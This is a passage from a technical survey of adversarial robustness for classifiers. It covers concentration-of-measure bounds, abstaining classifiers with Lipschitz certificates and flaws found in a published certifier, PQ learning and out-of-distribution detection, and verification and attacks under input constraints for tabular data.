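Almost any regularity in the data is enough to concentrate it in such a small volume, because halving the range of every colour value reduces the volume by a factor of 2³⁰⁷². The theorem is also of little use when one class dominates. Pal and colleagues give the example of data with 95% dogs and 5% cats, where a model that always predicts "dog" has a changed-label risk of 5% at any radius.

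A small volume is not sufficient for robustness either, because if two classes share the same tiny region, even an accurate classifier may not exist. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on overlap. Each class k must have a set S_k that contains at least 1 − δ of its inputs, and at most a share γ of the class's inputs may fall within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier with a changed-label risk of at most δ + γ then exists. It gives label k to every point within ε of S_k, except where these regions overlap.

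They use this to construct data on a sphere that avoids the limit found by Shafahi and colleagues. Class 1 lies in a small cap around a point P, with distances from P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 covers the rest of the sphere uniformly. In high dimensions, the cap has almost no area, so the density of class 1 near P is unbounded and Shafahi and colleagues' formula gives no guarantee. A flat cut along the edge of the cap separates the classes. An attacker who can move points by up to 0.01 can push the outermost tenth of class 1 over the edge but can reach almost none of class 2, because nearly all of its points are about a quarter of the way around the sphere from P. The changed-label risk is about 5%.

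### Measurements on real images

Natural images have no known formula for their distribution, so researchers have tried to measure the relevant properties from samples.

The distance between classes is the simplest to measure. Among the small colour photographs, Yang and colleagues found that the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in l∞, and the closest test and training images from different classes are 0.220 apart. Both distances are more than twice the usual perturbation radius of 0.031. The same held for handwritten digits, house numbers and a subset of ImageNet, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy pictures.

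This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in high dimensions almost any sample has large gaps. One example, adapted from *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019), uses 50,000 images of random static, each with 3,072 values between 0 and 1. An image is labeled "bright" if its values add up to more than 1,536. Almost certainly, every two of these images differ by more than 0.9 in at least one value, so the two classes seem even further apart than the classes of photographs. But the total brightness has a standard deviation of only 16, and changing every value by 8/255 in the same direction shifts the total by 96. An attacker can therefore move practically every image across the true boundary. If the label depended on the first value alone, the attacker could do this for only 6% of images.

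The distances between sampled images would be the same under both labelling rules. The better reason to believe in a gap between photographs of boats and dogs is that people rarely see one turn into the other after such a small change, although Bartoldson and colleagues found that this sometimes happens.

Concentration of measure is easier to estimate reliably. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) looked for a set of images that a classifier could get wrong while few other images lay close to that set. For l∞ distances, they grouped the most densely packed training images into boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. They then counted the test images within the perturbation radius of that error region. Because the shapes are simple, the share of sampled images inside them is close to the true share when there is enough data.

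On the colour photographs, with a radius of 8/255, one such region contained 5.9% of test images, and 18.1% lay in or near it. Concentration therefore does not rule out a classifier with an ordinary error rate of 6% and a wrong-label risk of 18%. Mahloujifar and colleagues also estimated the lowest possible risk at the ordinary error rate of a leading robust network of the time. The estimate was about 29%, while attacks on the network succeeded for 53% of images. For handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3, the estimated risk and the attack success rate were much closer, at 8.3% and 10.7%.

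Gilmer and colleagues had found a similar gap for digits with Euclidean distance. They constructed a region that contained 1% of the images and was 6.59 away from an image on average. An ordinary network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average.

A search like this gives only a lower bound on the robustness that concentration allows, since a better-placed region might expand even less. Prescott and colleagues searched among half-spaces, which lie on one side of a flat boundary, and found regions that expand less. For the colour photographs at 8/255, this raised the bound from about 82% to above 93%. They conclude that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial examples in these datasets.

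Models have improved since then but have not reached that level. The network that Bartoldson and colleagues attacked in 2024 scored just under 80%, even after excluding the images that no longer fitted their labels. This comparison is rough because the 93% applies to errors located where they do the least harm, and nobody has shown that an image classifier's errors could be located there.

Fawzi and colleagues tested their bound with a generative model trained on the same photographs. The bound implies that, for any classifier, changes of at most 10% of an image's length can switch the label of at least a quarter of the images. For a network trained to resist attacks, changes of 0.2% were enough, or 0.8% if the attacker could use only images from the generator. The bound therefore accounts for little of the network's weakness. Its relevance also depends on how well the generator, a 2015-era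 design with 100 Gaussian inputs, represents real photographs.

Fawzi and colleagues also conclude that if human vision withstands small changes, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional, because the theorem would apply to people too.

### Changing the pixels but not the task

Ding and colleagues changed the distribution directly by "saturating" the colour photographs. They pushed every colour value towards 0 or 1, which increases contrast but leaves most objects recognisable. To measure the effect, they trained new networks on the altered images and attacked them at the usual radius of 8/255.

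| Colour photographs | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| Strongly saturated (level 16) | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Both rows are for networks trained to resist attacks. Networks trained in the ordinary way kept almost the same accuracy at this level of saturation, so the difficulty of the task itself had barely changed. Blurring the edges of handwritten digits had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy under attack while ordinary accuracy stayed stable.

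This is partly because the radius stayed the same while the images moved apart. In the extreme case, every pixel value is 0 or 1, so a model can undo any change below 0.5 by rounding. Ding and colleagues trained a network on digits rounded to these values and proved that its changed-label risk on the test images was at most 3%. On the original digits, the same method gave an upper bound of 37.7%.

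Distance between the classes doesn't fully explain the difference in robustness. Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of the original and rounded digits until their average distance between classes matched that of the blurred ones. One measure of robustness was then 91.3% for the blurred digits, 94.6% for the originals and 98.6% for the rounded ones. The researchers also tested whether saturated images were more robust because pixel values near 0 and 1 leave the attacker less room within the permitted range, but the difference remained when the attacker could leave that range.

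These results make benchmark scores harder to interpret. Brightening or darkening the photographs, as a different camera setting might, noticeably changed accuracy under attack. In another test, networks trained on pictures of clothing reached 65.3% accuracy under attack, while networks trained on only the outlines of the same clothes reached 86.6%, even though outlines contain less information and are harder to classify without an attack. A robustness score from one dataset may therefore not apply to another, even if people would find the two tasks equally easy.

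### Whether training can find a robust classifier

Most of the positive results here show only that a robust classifier exists. Mahloujifar and colleagues warn that finding one that matches their error regions might be much harder or even infeasible, and Pal and colleagues give no general method for building theirs from data. Finding a robust classifier can also be computationally hard even when one is known to exist.

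Training can miss a solution that is easy to write down, as the two spheres show. A model that measures the distance from the centre and uses any threshold between 1 and 1.3 classifies every point correctly. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simple network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, described by 500 coefficients. The network is perfect exactly when all 500 lie between about 0.59 and 1. With an unlimited supply of fresh training points, it reached a perfect solution. With a million training points, it made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but 325 of its coefficients were outside that range. The effects of coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out for a typical input, but an attacker can look for inputs where they don't.

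They also started the network at a perfect solution and continued training, and errors appeared within 1,000 steps. Training reduced the average loss, which it was designed to minimise, while the loss on the worst inputs rose quickly.

The nearest-class rule that Yang and colleagues proved robust needs the complete classes, but for real images researchers have only a sample from each. *Adversarial Feature Alignment (2024)* points out that even when classes are well separated, an image can be closer to a sampled image from another class than to any sampled image from its own, so a model that copies the label of the nearest training image misclassifies it.

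*Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) tested whether the distance between classes indicates the best radius for training. On simple two-dimensional data, training at about twice the radius that this distance suggested gave the best overall accuracy. On the colour photographs, the best radius was less than a fifth of the suggested radius.

Some recent work studies the geometry of the networks rather than the geometry of the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the same kind of inequality to convolutional networks with random weights. It also cites earlier proofs that adversarial examples exist for trained two-layer networks. Such results can explain why particular networks fail even when a robust classifier exists for the same data.

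The measurements by Salvatore and colleagues in 2026 also suggest that the errors come from the networks. Real photographs of one class seem to occupy the kind of small region that robustness requires, but the networks give that class's label to inputs far outside it. Nobody knows the exact distribution of natural images, so it is still unknown whether any classifier could be fully robust on them at the usual radii.

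## Classifiers that may decline to answer

One way to avoid the boundary argument is to give the classifier an extra output, ⊥, for declining to answer. The classifier can then decline on a strip of inputs that separates those it labels "approve" from those it labels "refuse".

### Global robustness with an extra output

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, define global robustness for such a classifier F as

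∀x₁, x₂: ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε → F(x₁) = F(x₂), or F(x₁) = ⊥, or F(x₂) = ⊥.

Two inputs x₁ and x₂ within ε of each other cannot receive different real labels, though either may receive ⊥. The definition applies to all points in feature space, even random static, and does not involve a distribution. A classifier with several labels can satisfy it by keeping the regions with different labels more than ε apart and declining to label the inputs in between.

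Just outside the strip, an arbitrarily small change can turn a real label into ⊥, so the boundary argument would apply again if ⊥ counted as an ordinary label. An attacker can therefore still stop the classifier from answering, but can't turn one answer into another with a change of at most ε. How much this helps depends on what happens to the declined inputs. A lender can pass them to its staff, but getting no advice may be as dangerous for a pilot as getting the wrong advice.

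With categorical features, the classifier has to decline individual records. For the imaginary lender, the approved 40-year-old employee is one field away from two refused records, a retired person and a 19-year-old. At a radius of one field, the model could satisfy the definition for these three records by declining either the employee or both of the others. Declining the employee would affect 70% of the past applications within one field of the employee's record, compared with 0.5% for declining the other two.

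*Beyond Robustness* (2021), a paper on tree-based classifiers, notes that the same idea works for any classifier. One finds a region of feature space where the classifier's answers are stable, keeps its answers there and declines to answer (⊥) everywhere else.

### Computing when to decline

For neural networks, Leino and colleagues treat ⊥ as one more label with its own score:

1. For each label i, find a number Kᵢ such that moving the input by any distance changes the label's score by at most Kᵢ times that distance. This is an upper bound on the score's Lipschitz constant.
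2. Run the network on the input x and find the label j with the highest score, yⱼ.
3. For every other label i, compute yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε. Within a distance of ε, the rival's score can rise by at most Kᵢε and the leader's can fall by at most Kⱼε, so this figure credits the rival with both changes.
4. Let y_⊥ be the largest of these figures. If yⱼ is greater than y_⊥, answer j. Otherwise, answer ⊥.

The first of their two theorems is that whenever the new classifier gives a real label at x, the original network is locally robust at x with radius ε. This follows from step 3, because no other class can outscore the top class within that distance.

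By the second theorem, a classifier built with radius ε/2 is globally robust at radius ε. To see why, suppose that two inputs at most ε apart both receive real labels. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of each, so by the first theorem the original network gives the midpoint the same label as each input. The two inputs must therefore have the same label.

A program could give the same guarantee by running a verifier on every input and answering only after a successful proof, but a verifier can take hours on one input. The bounds Kᵢ hold over all of feature space, so a program can compute them once, after training. Each certificate then takes little more work than running the network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of such networks, points out that only the scores can have a Lipschitz constant, because the label jumps at the boundary.

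Both theorems hold for any network with valid bounds, however it was trained, while training affects how often the network declines to answer. Izza and Marques-Silva are therefore only partly right to describe this proposal as a move from checking robustness afterwards to training for it.

In the five-point example, K₁, the slope of the class 1 score, is about 0.932, and K₀ is 0 because the class 0 score is always zero. For global robustness at ε = 0.1, the construction uses a radius of 0.05 and adds 0.0466 to the rival's score. At x = 0.7, class 1 leads with a score of 0.0050, but the rival's increased score is 0.0466, so the classifier declines to answer. At x = 0.4, class 0 leads with a score of 0 and the rival's increased score is −0.228, so the classifier answers 0.

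| | Learned threshold, 0.6946 | Threshold moved to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs declined | 0.6446 to 0.7446 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| Training points 0, 0.3 and 0.4 | answers 0 | answers 0 |
| Training point 0.7 | declines | answers 1 |
| Training point 1.0 | answers 1 | answers 1 |

Both classifiers are globally robust at the same radius and decline to answer in a strip of the same width. The one with the threshold at 0.55 is more useful because no training points fall in its strip. A radius of 0.1 would double the width of each strip, but each classifier would still treat all five points as it does now.

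### How often the network answers

A classifier that always returns ⊥ also satisfies the definition, so the guarantee is useful only if the classifier also answers enough inputs correctly. Leino and colleagues call the share of inputs answered correctly verified-robust accuracy and measure it on test images. Unlike the guarantee, this measure depends on a distribution of inputs. It also limits changed-label risk. If the classifier, built with radius ε, answers 60% of inputs correctly, the original network's changed-label risk at that radius is at most 40%.

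The bounds Kᵢ determine how often the network declines. The simplest way to calculate one is to find the most that each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs, and multiply these figures together. For an ordinary network trained on small colour photographs, Leino and colleagues got a bound above ten million, which is useless because the network would decline almost everything. They therefore included ⊥ during training as a label that is never correct, so that the network was penalised whenever it declined. This reduced the bound to 15.8. They then searched for pairs of inputs whose scores differed sharply and showed that the true value was at least 11.0, so the bound could not have been much lower.

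| Images | Euclidean radius | Correct if never allowed to decline | Correct under attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 1.58 | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| Colour photographs | 0.14 | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |

At the larger radius for digits, the network declined to answer on 34% of the images even though its top label was correct. Attacks failed on more than half of these images, so many of the refusals may have been unnecessary.

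These were the best results of their kind in 2021. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) cites 78.1%, from a 2024 paper, as the best figure for the colour photographs at a radius of 0.14. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports better results on the same photographs, and on ImageNet it improves on earlier networks of this type by up to 8% at a radius of 1.

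Hu and colleagues' networks have one to two billion parameters, while most earlier ones had at most 32 million. Multiplying the layers' bounds gives a tight result only if each layer roughly preserves distances, so they use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. They also avoid attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions, because its rate of change is hard to bound. Their network instead shifts some features to neighbouring positions, which leaves all distances unchanged.

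*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names such networks and randomized smoothing as the two leading certified methods for Euclidean distances. In the 2021 comparison, smoothing certified 64.2% of the colour photographs, more than the networks did, but it took over ten hours for the 10,000 test images, while the networks took 0.4 seconds. Its certificates also have a small chance of being wrong.

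These percentages are not comparable with scores on the usual benchmark, which allows changes within an l∞ radius of 8/255. Such changes can have a Euclidean length of up to about 12 times the radius of 0.14 used here.

### When the certifier is wrong

The two theorems are about the method, but users rely on a program that implements it. Tobler and colleagues examined the program that Leino and colleagues had published and found three faults that an attacker could exploit.

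One error was in the calculation of the bounds. The program repeatedly multiplied a vector by a layer's weights and rescaled the result to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, it added a billionth to the length each time, which made the bound too low for layers with very small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit network, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next. This left the network's answers essentially unchanged, but the program now reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58. Among the 10,000 test images, they found adversarial examples for 8,682 that the program had certified as robust.

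The program also handled ties incorrectly. When it searched for the strongest rival, it ignored every label tied for the top score instead of only the top label itself. If all the scores were equal, no rival remained, so the program certified the answer at any radius. No certificate can be correct for such an input, because it lies exactly on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the network's weights can find these inputs with an ordinary search.

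The third fault came from rounding. For a network with extremely small weights, the program calculated a bound of zero and certified every answer.

The method for finding the bounds was also unsuitable in principle, because it approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the bound is too low and the certified radius too large. For example, suppose a layer multiplies one feature by 3 and another by 4, so it stretches differences by at most a factor of 4. Starting from a vector with two equal entries, the method gives 3.54, then 3.78, then 3.92. Tobler and colleagues used a newer method, Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above and in this example gives 5, then 4.28, then 4.05.

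The certifier is written in Dafny, a language that lets a computer check a proof that a program meets its specification. It uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. On a network that classifies digits, at a radius of 0.3, 95.40% of test images were both classified correctly and certified, 0.01 percentage points below the unverified program's figure. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes, and checking each answer after that took about 8 milliseconds.

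So far it handles only a simple type of network. The best such network that Tobler and colleagues trained classified 57.7% of the colour photographs correctly, and 35.95% were both correctly classified and certified. Computing the bounds took 19 hours.

The proof accounts for rounding in the certifier's arithmetic but treats the network as a function of real numbers, while the network that people use rounds its results. *No Soundness in the Real World* shows how an attacker could exploit this difference. In one common number format with rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ evaluated from left to right gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. An attacker can build such a sum into a network so that it behaves well in exact arithmetic but switches classes on a machine that adds in a particular order. Every verifier tested in the paper was vulnerable to this kind of attack. Verifying the network with exact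 arithmetic doesn't help unless the network also runs with exact arithmetic.

### Test inputs from any source

Even a flawless certifier guarantees only that nearby inputs don't receive conflicting answers, and those answers can still be wrong. For example, the threshold classifier labels the input 50 as class 1 by a large margin, although none of its training points is above 1. To limit wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs, a classifier needs a different criterion for declining.

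In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) allow the test inputs to be anything. One of their examples is a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which contain no signs of COVID-19. Another is a filter for explicit images. People may place a large coloured rectangle over a picture to get it past the filter, so their changes need not be invisible.

They argue that a learner in this setting must be able to decline, since the training data may contain no information about the inputs that arrive. They also argue that it must see the test inputs, without their labels, before deciding which ones to answer. Without seeing them first, the learner is exposed to an attacker who finds a single mistake and submits that input repeatedly until nearly all of the answers are wrong.

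Let P be the distribution of training inputs and Q the distribution of test inputs. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return a classifier for which

Pr[declines x, with x drawn from P] + Pr[answers x wrongly, with x drawn from Q] ≤ η.

This is called PQ learning, and P and Q may be any two distributions. The definition limits refusals only on P, because if Q consists entirely of strange inputs, declining all of them may be right. If Q equals P, the limit applies to Q too.

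Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Choose a function h from the class that fits the training examples.
2. Look for another function in the class that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs that remain.
3. If there is one, decline every input on which the two functions disagree, and repeat step 2.
4. If there is none, answer all remaining inputs with h.

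This solves the dictator example, in which the label is either the first or the second bit and the training data contains only strings where the two are equal. If the learner has chosen the first bit as h and the attacker flips one of these bits in every test string, the second bit agrees with h on all the training examples and disagrees with it on all the test strings. Rejectron therefore declines any string in which the two bits differ. It makes no errors and still answers every string from the training distribution.

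Errors are rare because the true function belongs to the class and agrees with h on all the training examples. If h were wrong on many of the remaining test inputs, the true function would qualify in step 2 and the algorithm could not stop. Refusals on P are rare because the algorithm never declines a training example, and new inputs from P resemble those examples.

For a class of VC dimension d, with m labelled and m unlabelled examples, let

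r = √(8d ln(2m)/m) + 8 ln(16/δ)/m.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that Rejectron then declines at most a share r of inputs from P and is wrong on at most a share 2r of those from Q. For a single threshold on the number line, with m = 100,000 and 99% confidence, these limits are 3.2% and 6.4%. Halving these limits takes about four times as many examples, whereas in ordinary learning doubling the number of examples roughly halves the error. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid this slower improvement for every class.

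A similar guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the training data, the true function and h, and then replaces any of the test inputs. The attacker must submit the whole test set before the learner decides what to decline. This works for a website that reviews a day's uploaded images together, but not for a system that must answer each query immediately.

The guarantee also assumes that the true labelling rule stays the same and belongs to the class. If even the best function in the class has a small error rate on both distributions, the best possible bound on the total of errors and refusals grows with the square root of that rate.

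A classifier may also decline to answer more often for some groups of people than for others. Goldwasser and colleagues cite commercial programs that classified gender from photographs of faces and were highly inaccurate for people with dark skin, probably because the training data contained mostly light-skinned faces. A classifier that declined those photographs would make fewer mistakes but would still serve these people badly. Goldwasser and colleagues advise collecting more varied data in such cases, or not using machine learning at all.

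### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

Rejectron depends on a routine that, for any set of labelled examples, finds the function in the class that makes the fewest errors. This problem is NP-hard even for some very simple classes. To find faster methods, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner accept or reject the test set as a whole. If it accepts, its error rate on the test distribution must be at most η. If the training and test distributions are identical, it must accept with high probability. It may reject whenever the two distributions differ, even if the shift is harmless.

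One of their methods applies to linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, with training inputs from a Gaussian distribution. The learner estimates the direction of the boundary so precisely that the label is uncertain only in a thin wedge. It then counts the test inputs in that wedge and accepts if there are few. This avoids checking whether the training and test distributions are alike, which could take a number of samples exponential in the number of features.

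For other classes, the learner compares averages of products of features in the test set with those in the training distribution, rejects if they differ too much, and otherwise fits a polynomial to the training data. This works for small decision trees and some other classes, but not for every class. For monotone functions of n bits (those that never switch from 1 to 0 when a bit changes from 0 to 1), known ordinary learning methods take time exponential in roughly √n, but Klivans and colleagues prove that any learner of their type needs time exponential in n.

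In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that an efficient method for rejecting whole test sets gives an efficient method for declining individual inputs, and vice versa, if the training distribution can be anything. This holds even though rejecting a whole test set seems much cruder. When a learner rejects a test set, its decision can be used to tell training inputs from test inputs at least slightly better than chance. Combining many of these weak predictions divides feature space into regions where either the learner accepts or nearly all inputs come from one of the two distributions. The classifier then declines inputs in the regions where nearly all come from the test distribution.

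The equivalence also means that if one problem is hard, so is the other. An efficient method for linear classifiers would give an efficient way to learn DNF formulas (rules made of several alternative lists of conditions), and nobody had found one when the paper appeared in May 2026. The 2023 results avoid this obstacle because they assume a particular training distribution. Klivans and colleagues show that queries also avoid it. If the learner can ask for the labels of inputs of its choice before it sees the test set, it can learn linear classifiers efficiently for any pair of distributions and decline individual inputs.

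*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends PQ learning to programs that imitate an expert's sequence of actions. Such a program can stop partway through a task when conditions no longer resemble those in its training.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is a simpler approach, in which the classifier inspects each input as it arrives and declines it if it doesn't come from the training distribution. In general, this is impossible without assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs.

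For example, suppose the roughly one million strings of 20 bits are split in half at random, and P produces the strings in one half with equal probability while Q does the same with the other half. A detector is given 1,000 examples from P and must then decide whether a new string came from P or Q. A new string from P has about a 0.2% chance of being among those examples. If it isn't, the detector can't distinguish it from a string from Q, because the split was random. No detector can therefore do more than 0.2 percentage points better than chance.

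Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, use PAC learning to study the problem for test data that may include classes absent from training. They prove several impossibility theorems, then identify practical situations in which the conditions of those theorems don't hold and detection is learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that some of the negative results disappear if the number of examples needed may vary from case to case. In the example with 20-bit strings, about 2.4 million examples would include 99% of the strings that P can produce, and the detector could then flag any string it hadn't seen. But the number of examples required would grow without limit as the strings got longer.

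Practical detectors have a poor record against attackers. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Carlini and Wagner tested ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples and got past all of them.

These limits are consistent with the guarantee for Rejectron, which only has to avoid wrong answers and doesn't have to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the label of each 20-bit string is the bit at some fixed position. A thousand examples from P are almost certainly enough to identify the position, so the learner can label every string from Q correctly even though it can't tell those strings from the ones in P. If the labels follow no rule, the class of possible functions has a VC dimension of about a million, and the bound for Rejectron guarantees nothing with 1,000 examples.

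## Proofs over a stated set of allowed inputs

A robustness proof can be limited to inputs that obey stated rules. If those rules exclude inputs near the classifier's boundary, the classifier doesn't have to decline them, and the proof can cover every allowed input without contradicting the boundary argument. Someone still has to get the rules right and make sure that inputs follow them.

### Adding rules to the search

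To limit a proof of global robustness to inputs that satisfy a rule ξ, one adds the rule to the solver's search for a counterexample, once for each of the two inputs:

ξ(v) ∧ ξ(x) ∧ ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε ∧ κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the classifier is globally robust on the allowed inputs. Linear rules, such as "years in work are at most age minus 16", are easy to add to a solver like Reluplex, which already works with linear constraints. A rule that contains "or" splits the search into cases, and a rule with products or powers needs a different kind of solver or an approximation.

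Leaving out a true rule is fairly harmless. The proof then covers more inputs than necessary, and at worst the verifier reports a counterexample that could never occur. Adding a false rule, like the lender's rule that nobody retires before 50, is worse because it excludes inputs that can occur. If two rules contradict each other, no input satisfies both, and the verifier will "prove" anything.

The boundary argument fails when the rules for allowed inputs leave a gap wider than ε between allowed inputs with different labels, as in the earlier version of the five-point example that allows only inputs from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.7 to 1. The table gives, for each of two thresholds, the radius below which the classifier is robust at every allowed base point.

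| | Learned threshold, 0.6946 | Threshold moved to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed point must also be allowed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Perturbed point may be any number | about 0.0054 | 0.15 |

In the first row, the threshold's position doesn't matter because no allowed input can reach it. In the second row, no classifier that separates the two intervals can be robust at a radius above 0.15, because larger balls around 0.4 and 0.7 would overlap.

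However, if just one more value, 0.55, turns out to be possible, the radius in the first row drops from 0.3 to 0.15 for any classifier that separates the intervals. Whichever label 0.55 gets, it lies 0.15 from an allowed input with the other label.

Rules can create gaps between categorical inputs too. The last digit of a payment card number is a check digit, calculated so that no two valid numbers differ in exactly one digit. Any classifier that receives only valid card numbers is therefore globally robust at a radius of one changed digit, even if its answers are wrong.

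### Sensor ranges and safe regions

The simplest way to define the allowed inputs is to set a lower and upper limit on each one. ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex, measures the distance to an intruder (0 to 60,760 feet), two angles (a full circle each) and the speeds of both aircraft (up to 1,200 feet per second). Any combination of values within these ranges is allowed, so the inputs form one box without gaps. A network that gives more than one piece of advice must switch between them somewhere inside the box, so the boundary argument still applies even though the ranges exclude impossible sensor readings.

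Katz and colleagues avoided the problem by checking smaller regions where they knew what the network should or should not advise. In one of these regions, the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, slightly to the left and flying almost exactly in the opposite direction, and both aircraft fly at no more than 400 feet per second. Reluplex proved in about five hours that the network always advises a strong right turn there. This region makes up about six billionths of the full box. They also tried to prove over the full box that one network never advises a strong turn if the aircraft are far apart vertically, but the solver ran out of time.

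A failed proof can also mean that the requirement was wrong. One property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. Another counterexample revealed a real discrepancy between one network and the lookup table the networks were meant to replace, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

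Choosing regions by hand requires an expert who knows the right answer in each one. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) derives the regions from data instead. It groups labelled inputs into clusters and keeps splitting any cluster that contains more than one label. It then shrinks each cluster to a ball whose radius is the average distance of the cluster's members from its centre. The method assumes that every point in the ball has the cluster's label as its true label, so a verifier can check the ball for wrong answers.

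On one aircraft network, about 2.7 million labelled inputs formed 7,100 clusters with more than one member. Gopinath and colleagues gave Reluplex up to 12 hours for each of the 40 densest clusters. It proved 18 safe and found counterexamples in 6. It ran out of time on at least 12 others, although it had already ruled out some wrong answers in 9 of these.

The network's developers then supplied a rule that counterexamples were likely to matter when the intruder's heading and both speeds matched those of nearby inputs that the network classifies correctly. Gopinath and colleagues searched the six clusters again with these three values fixed, first to those at the cluster's centre and then to their most common combination. In two clusters, neither search found a counterexample, which is weaker than a proof for every combination that the rule allows. In the other four clusters, the experts accepted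 the counterexamples as valid but considered them unimportant borderline cases.

The proofs also cover less space than the clusters. The method builds clusters for this network using Euclidean distance, which Reluplex can't handle, so Reluplex checks a smaller region in which the sizes of the changes to all five inputs add up to no more than the radius. In five dimensions, this region fills about 5% of the Euclidean ball of the same radius.

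The method found no completely safe region on handwritten digits. Each of the ten densest clusters contained counterexamples, and in eight of them the solver found a counterexample for every wrong digit.

Izza and Marques-Silva object that proofs for particular regions have limitations similar to those of proofs for a fixed list of points. A region is better than a list because it covers infinitely many new inputs. But they are right that such proofs don't show how many future inputs will fall inside the regions, and 40 clusters out of thousands leave most of the input space unchecked.

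### Rules between columns

Tables of data have more useful rules, because their columns often depend on each other. In a record of a loan, the monthly installment I follows from the amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L R (1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

At 1% monthly interest, a loan of 10,000 has a monthly installment of about 332 over 36 months, or 222 over 60. If an attacker changes the number of months but not the installment, the record becomes inconsistent.

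Attacks designed for images ignore such rules. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports that one attack, run without constraints, put numbers as high as 247,739 into a categorical column called "State", while a version with constraints produced only sensible values. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial models, does not count records that break the rules as realistic adversarial examples.

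Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, developed a small language for writing these rules with arithmetic, comparisons, "and" and "or". A program turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when a record obeys the rule and grows the further the record is from obeying it. For example, one rule for web addresses requires the hostname to be no longer than the whole address. A record with a 30-character hostname and a 25-character address gets a penalty of 5.

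Their strongest attack starts with many copies of a real record, which already obeys the rules. It repeatedly mixes and mutates the copies, selecting those that best lower the model's score for the true class, stay close to the original and keep the penalties low. They compared it with standard attacks that ignore the rules, on loan applications, malware, phishing addresses and network traffic from hijacked computers.

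| Model | Standard attack changes the label | Standard attack also obeys the rules | New attack changes the label and obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, loans | 22.2% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Neural network, network traffic | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Random forest, loans | 11.9% | 0% | 41.5% |
| Random forest, network traffic | 13.0% | 0% | 5.4% |
| Random forest, malware | 52.0% | 0% | 39.3% |
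| Random forest, phishing | 11.3% | 8.5% | 31.9% |

Someone who ran only the standard attacks and discarded the invalid results would conclude that both neural networks were perfectly robust, when they have almost no robustness. The rules make some attacks harder. On malware, the new attack changed the label in every case if rule-breaking records counted, but in only 39.3% of cases if they did not. The low figures for random forests do not prove robustness either, since a better search might find more successful attacks.

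*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, by Ryan Sheatsley and others, found a similar pattern in data on network intrusions and phishing. Up to 82% of the adversarial examples from standard attacks broke rules that the researchers had learned from the data, and enforcing those rules raised the models' accuracy by up to 34%.

Invalid adversarial examples are hard to repair afterwards. When Simonetto and colleagues used a solver to move the results of a standard attack to the nearest valid record, either the record no longer fooled the model or the solver found no solution within the radius. *CaFA* (2025) learns rules from the data, respects the data types during the search, and uses a solver only for the final repair. On three datasets, it produced more valid adversarial examples than the attack by Simonetto and colleagues, with less effort from the attacker. A false learned rule does less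 harm in an attack than in a proof, because it only makes the attacker miss some valid examples.

Rules can also serve as a defence. Simonetto and colleagues added artificial rules to the data and report that this protected models as effectively as retraining them on valid adversarial examples. Such retraining cut the success rate of their strongest attack from 100% to 0.8% on the neural network for traffic data, but only from 97.5% to 85.2% on the loan data.

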